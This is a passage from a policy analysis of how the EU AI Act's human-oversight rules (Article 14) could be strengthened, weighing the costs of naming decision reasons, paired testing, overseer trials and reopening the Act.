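|---|---|---|
| Name the reasons that a system must respond to | Part of tracking | Someone must choose them, and providers may neglect the rest |
| Tell overseers what they may have to answer for | Recognition of responsibility | Little money, but some overseers may become defensive |
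| Require a person at the provider with knowledge, power and awareness | Tracing at the design end | Some supply chains may have no such person |
| Require trials with real overseers | Evidence that oversight works | Staff time and expertise, again after major updates |
| Require public bodies to justify a system and get approval | Responsibility for the choice to use it | Delay, and the loss of some useful systems |

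Naming reasons is the only one of these changes that would affect the machine's behaviour in every case. The Act could require providers to list the facts that must or must not affect an output, and to publish the results of paired tests. These tests would cost little for software. Testing ten reasons with 200 pairs of CVs each would require 4,000 scores, which the garden centre's tool produces in a week. Testing a bus costs far more, because each run needs a track, a crew and perhaps a child-sized dummy. Legislators could set the reasons that protect applicants and let employers add their own, such as gardening experience, as long as these don't discriminate unlawfully.

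A trial costs more for each user. If a provider tested 20 recruiters for one eight-hour day, it would pay for 160 hours of their time and for someone to design and analyse the experiment. A company with hundreds of customers can afford that, but a garden centre would have to rely on the provider's trial and a short test of its own recruiter.

The policy brief *Human oversight done right* proposes rewriting Article 14 to acknowledge that people often struggle to assess algorithmic recommendations, and testing whether oversight can prevent harm. Such an amendment would also have to specify what happens when overseers fail the test, because failure would have no effect unless the provider then had to improve the system or withdraw it from that use.

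Reopening the Act is also politically risky. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that the 2026 amendments should have gone through the Article 112 review process, and that the way they were made sets a dangerous precedent. Supporters of stronger oversight would invite the same criticism if they bypassed that review, and other legislators could use the opportunity to weaken Article 14. Laux's approach would avoid reopening the Act. He thought reading a duty to run trials into the Commission's proposal went too far, but he wants technical standards to require providers or deployers to disclose how well their overseers perform. The standard on human oversight is unfinished, so its drafters could still add such a rule.
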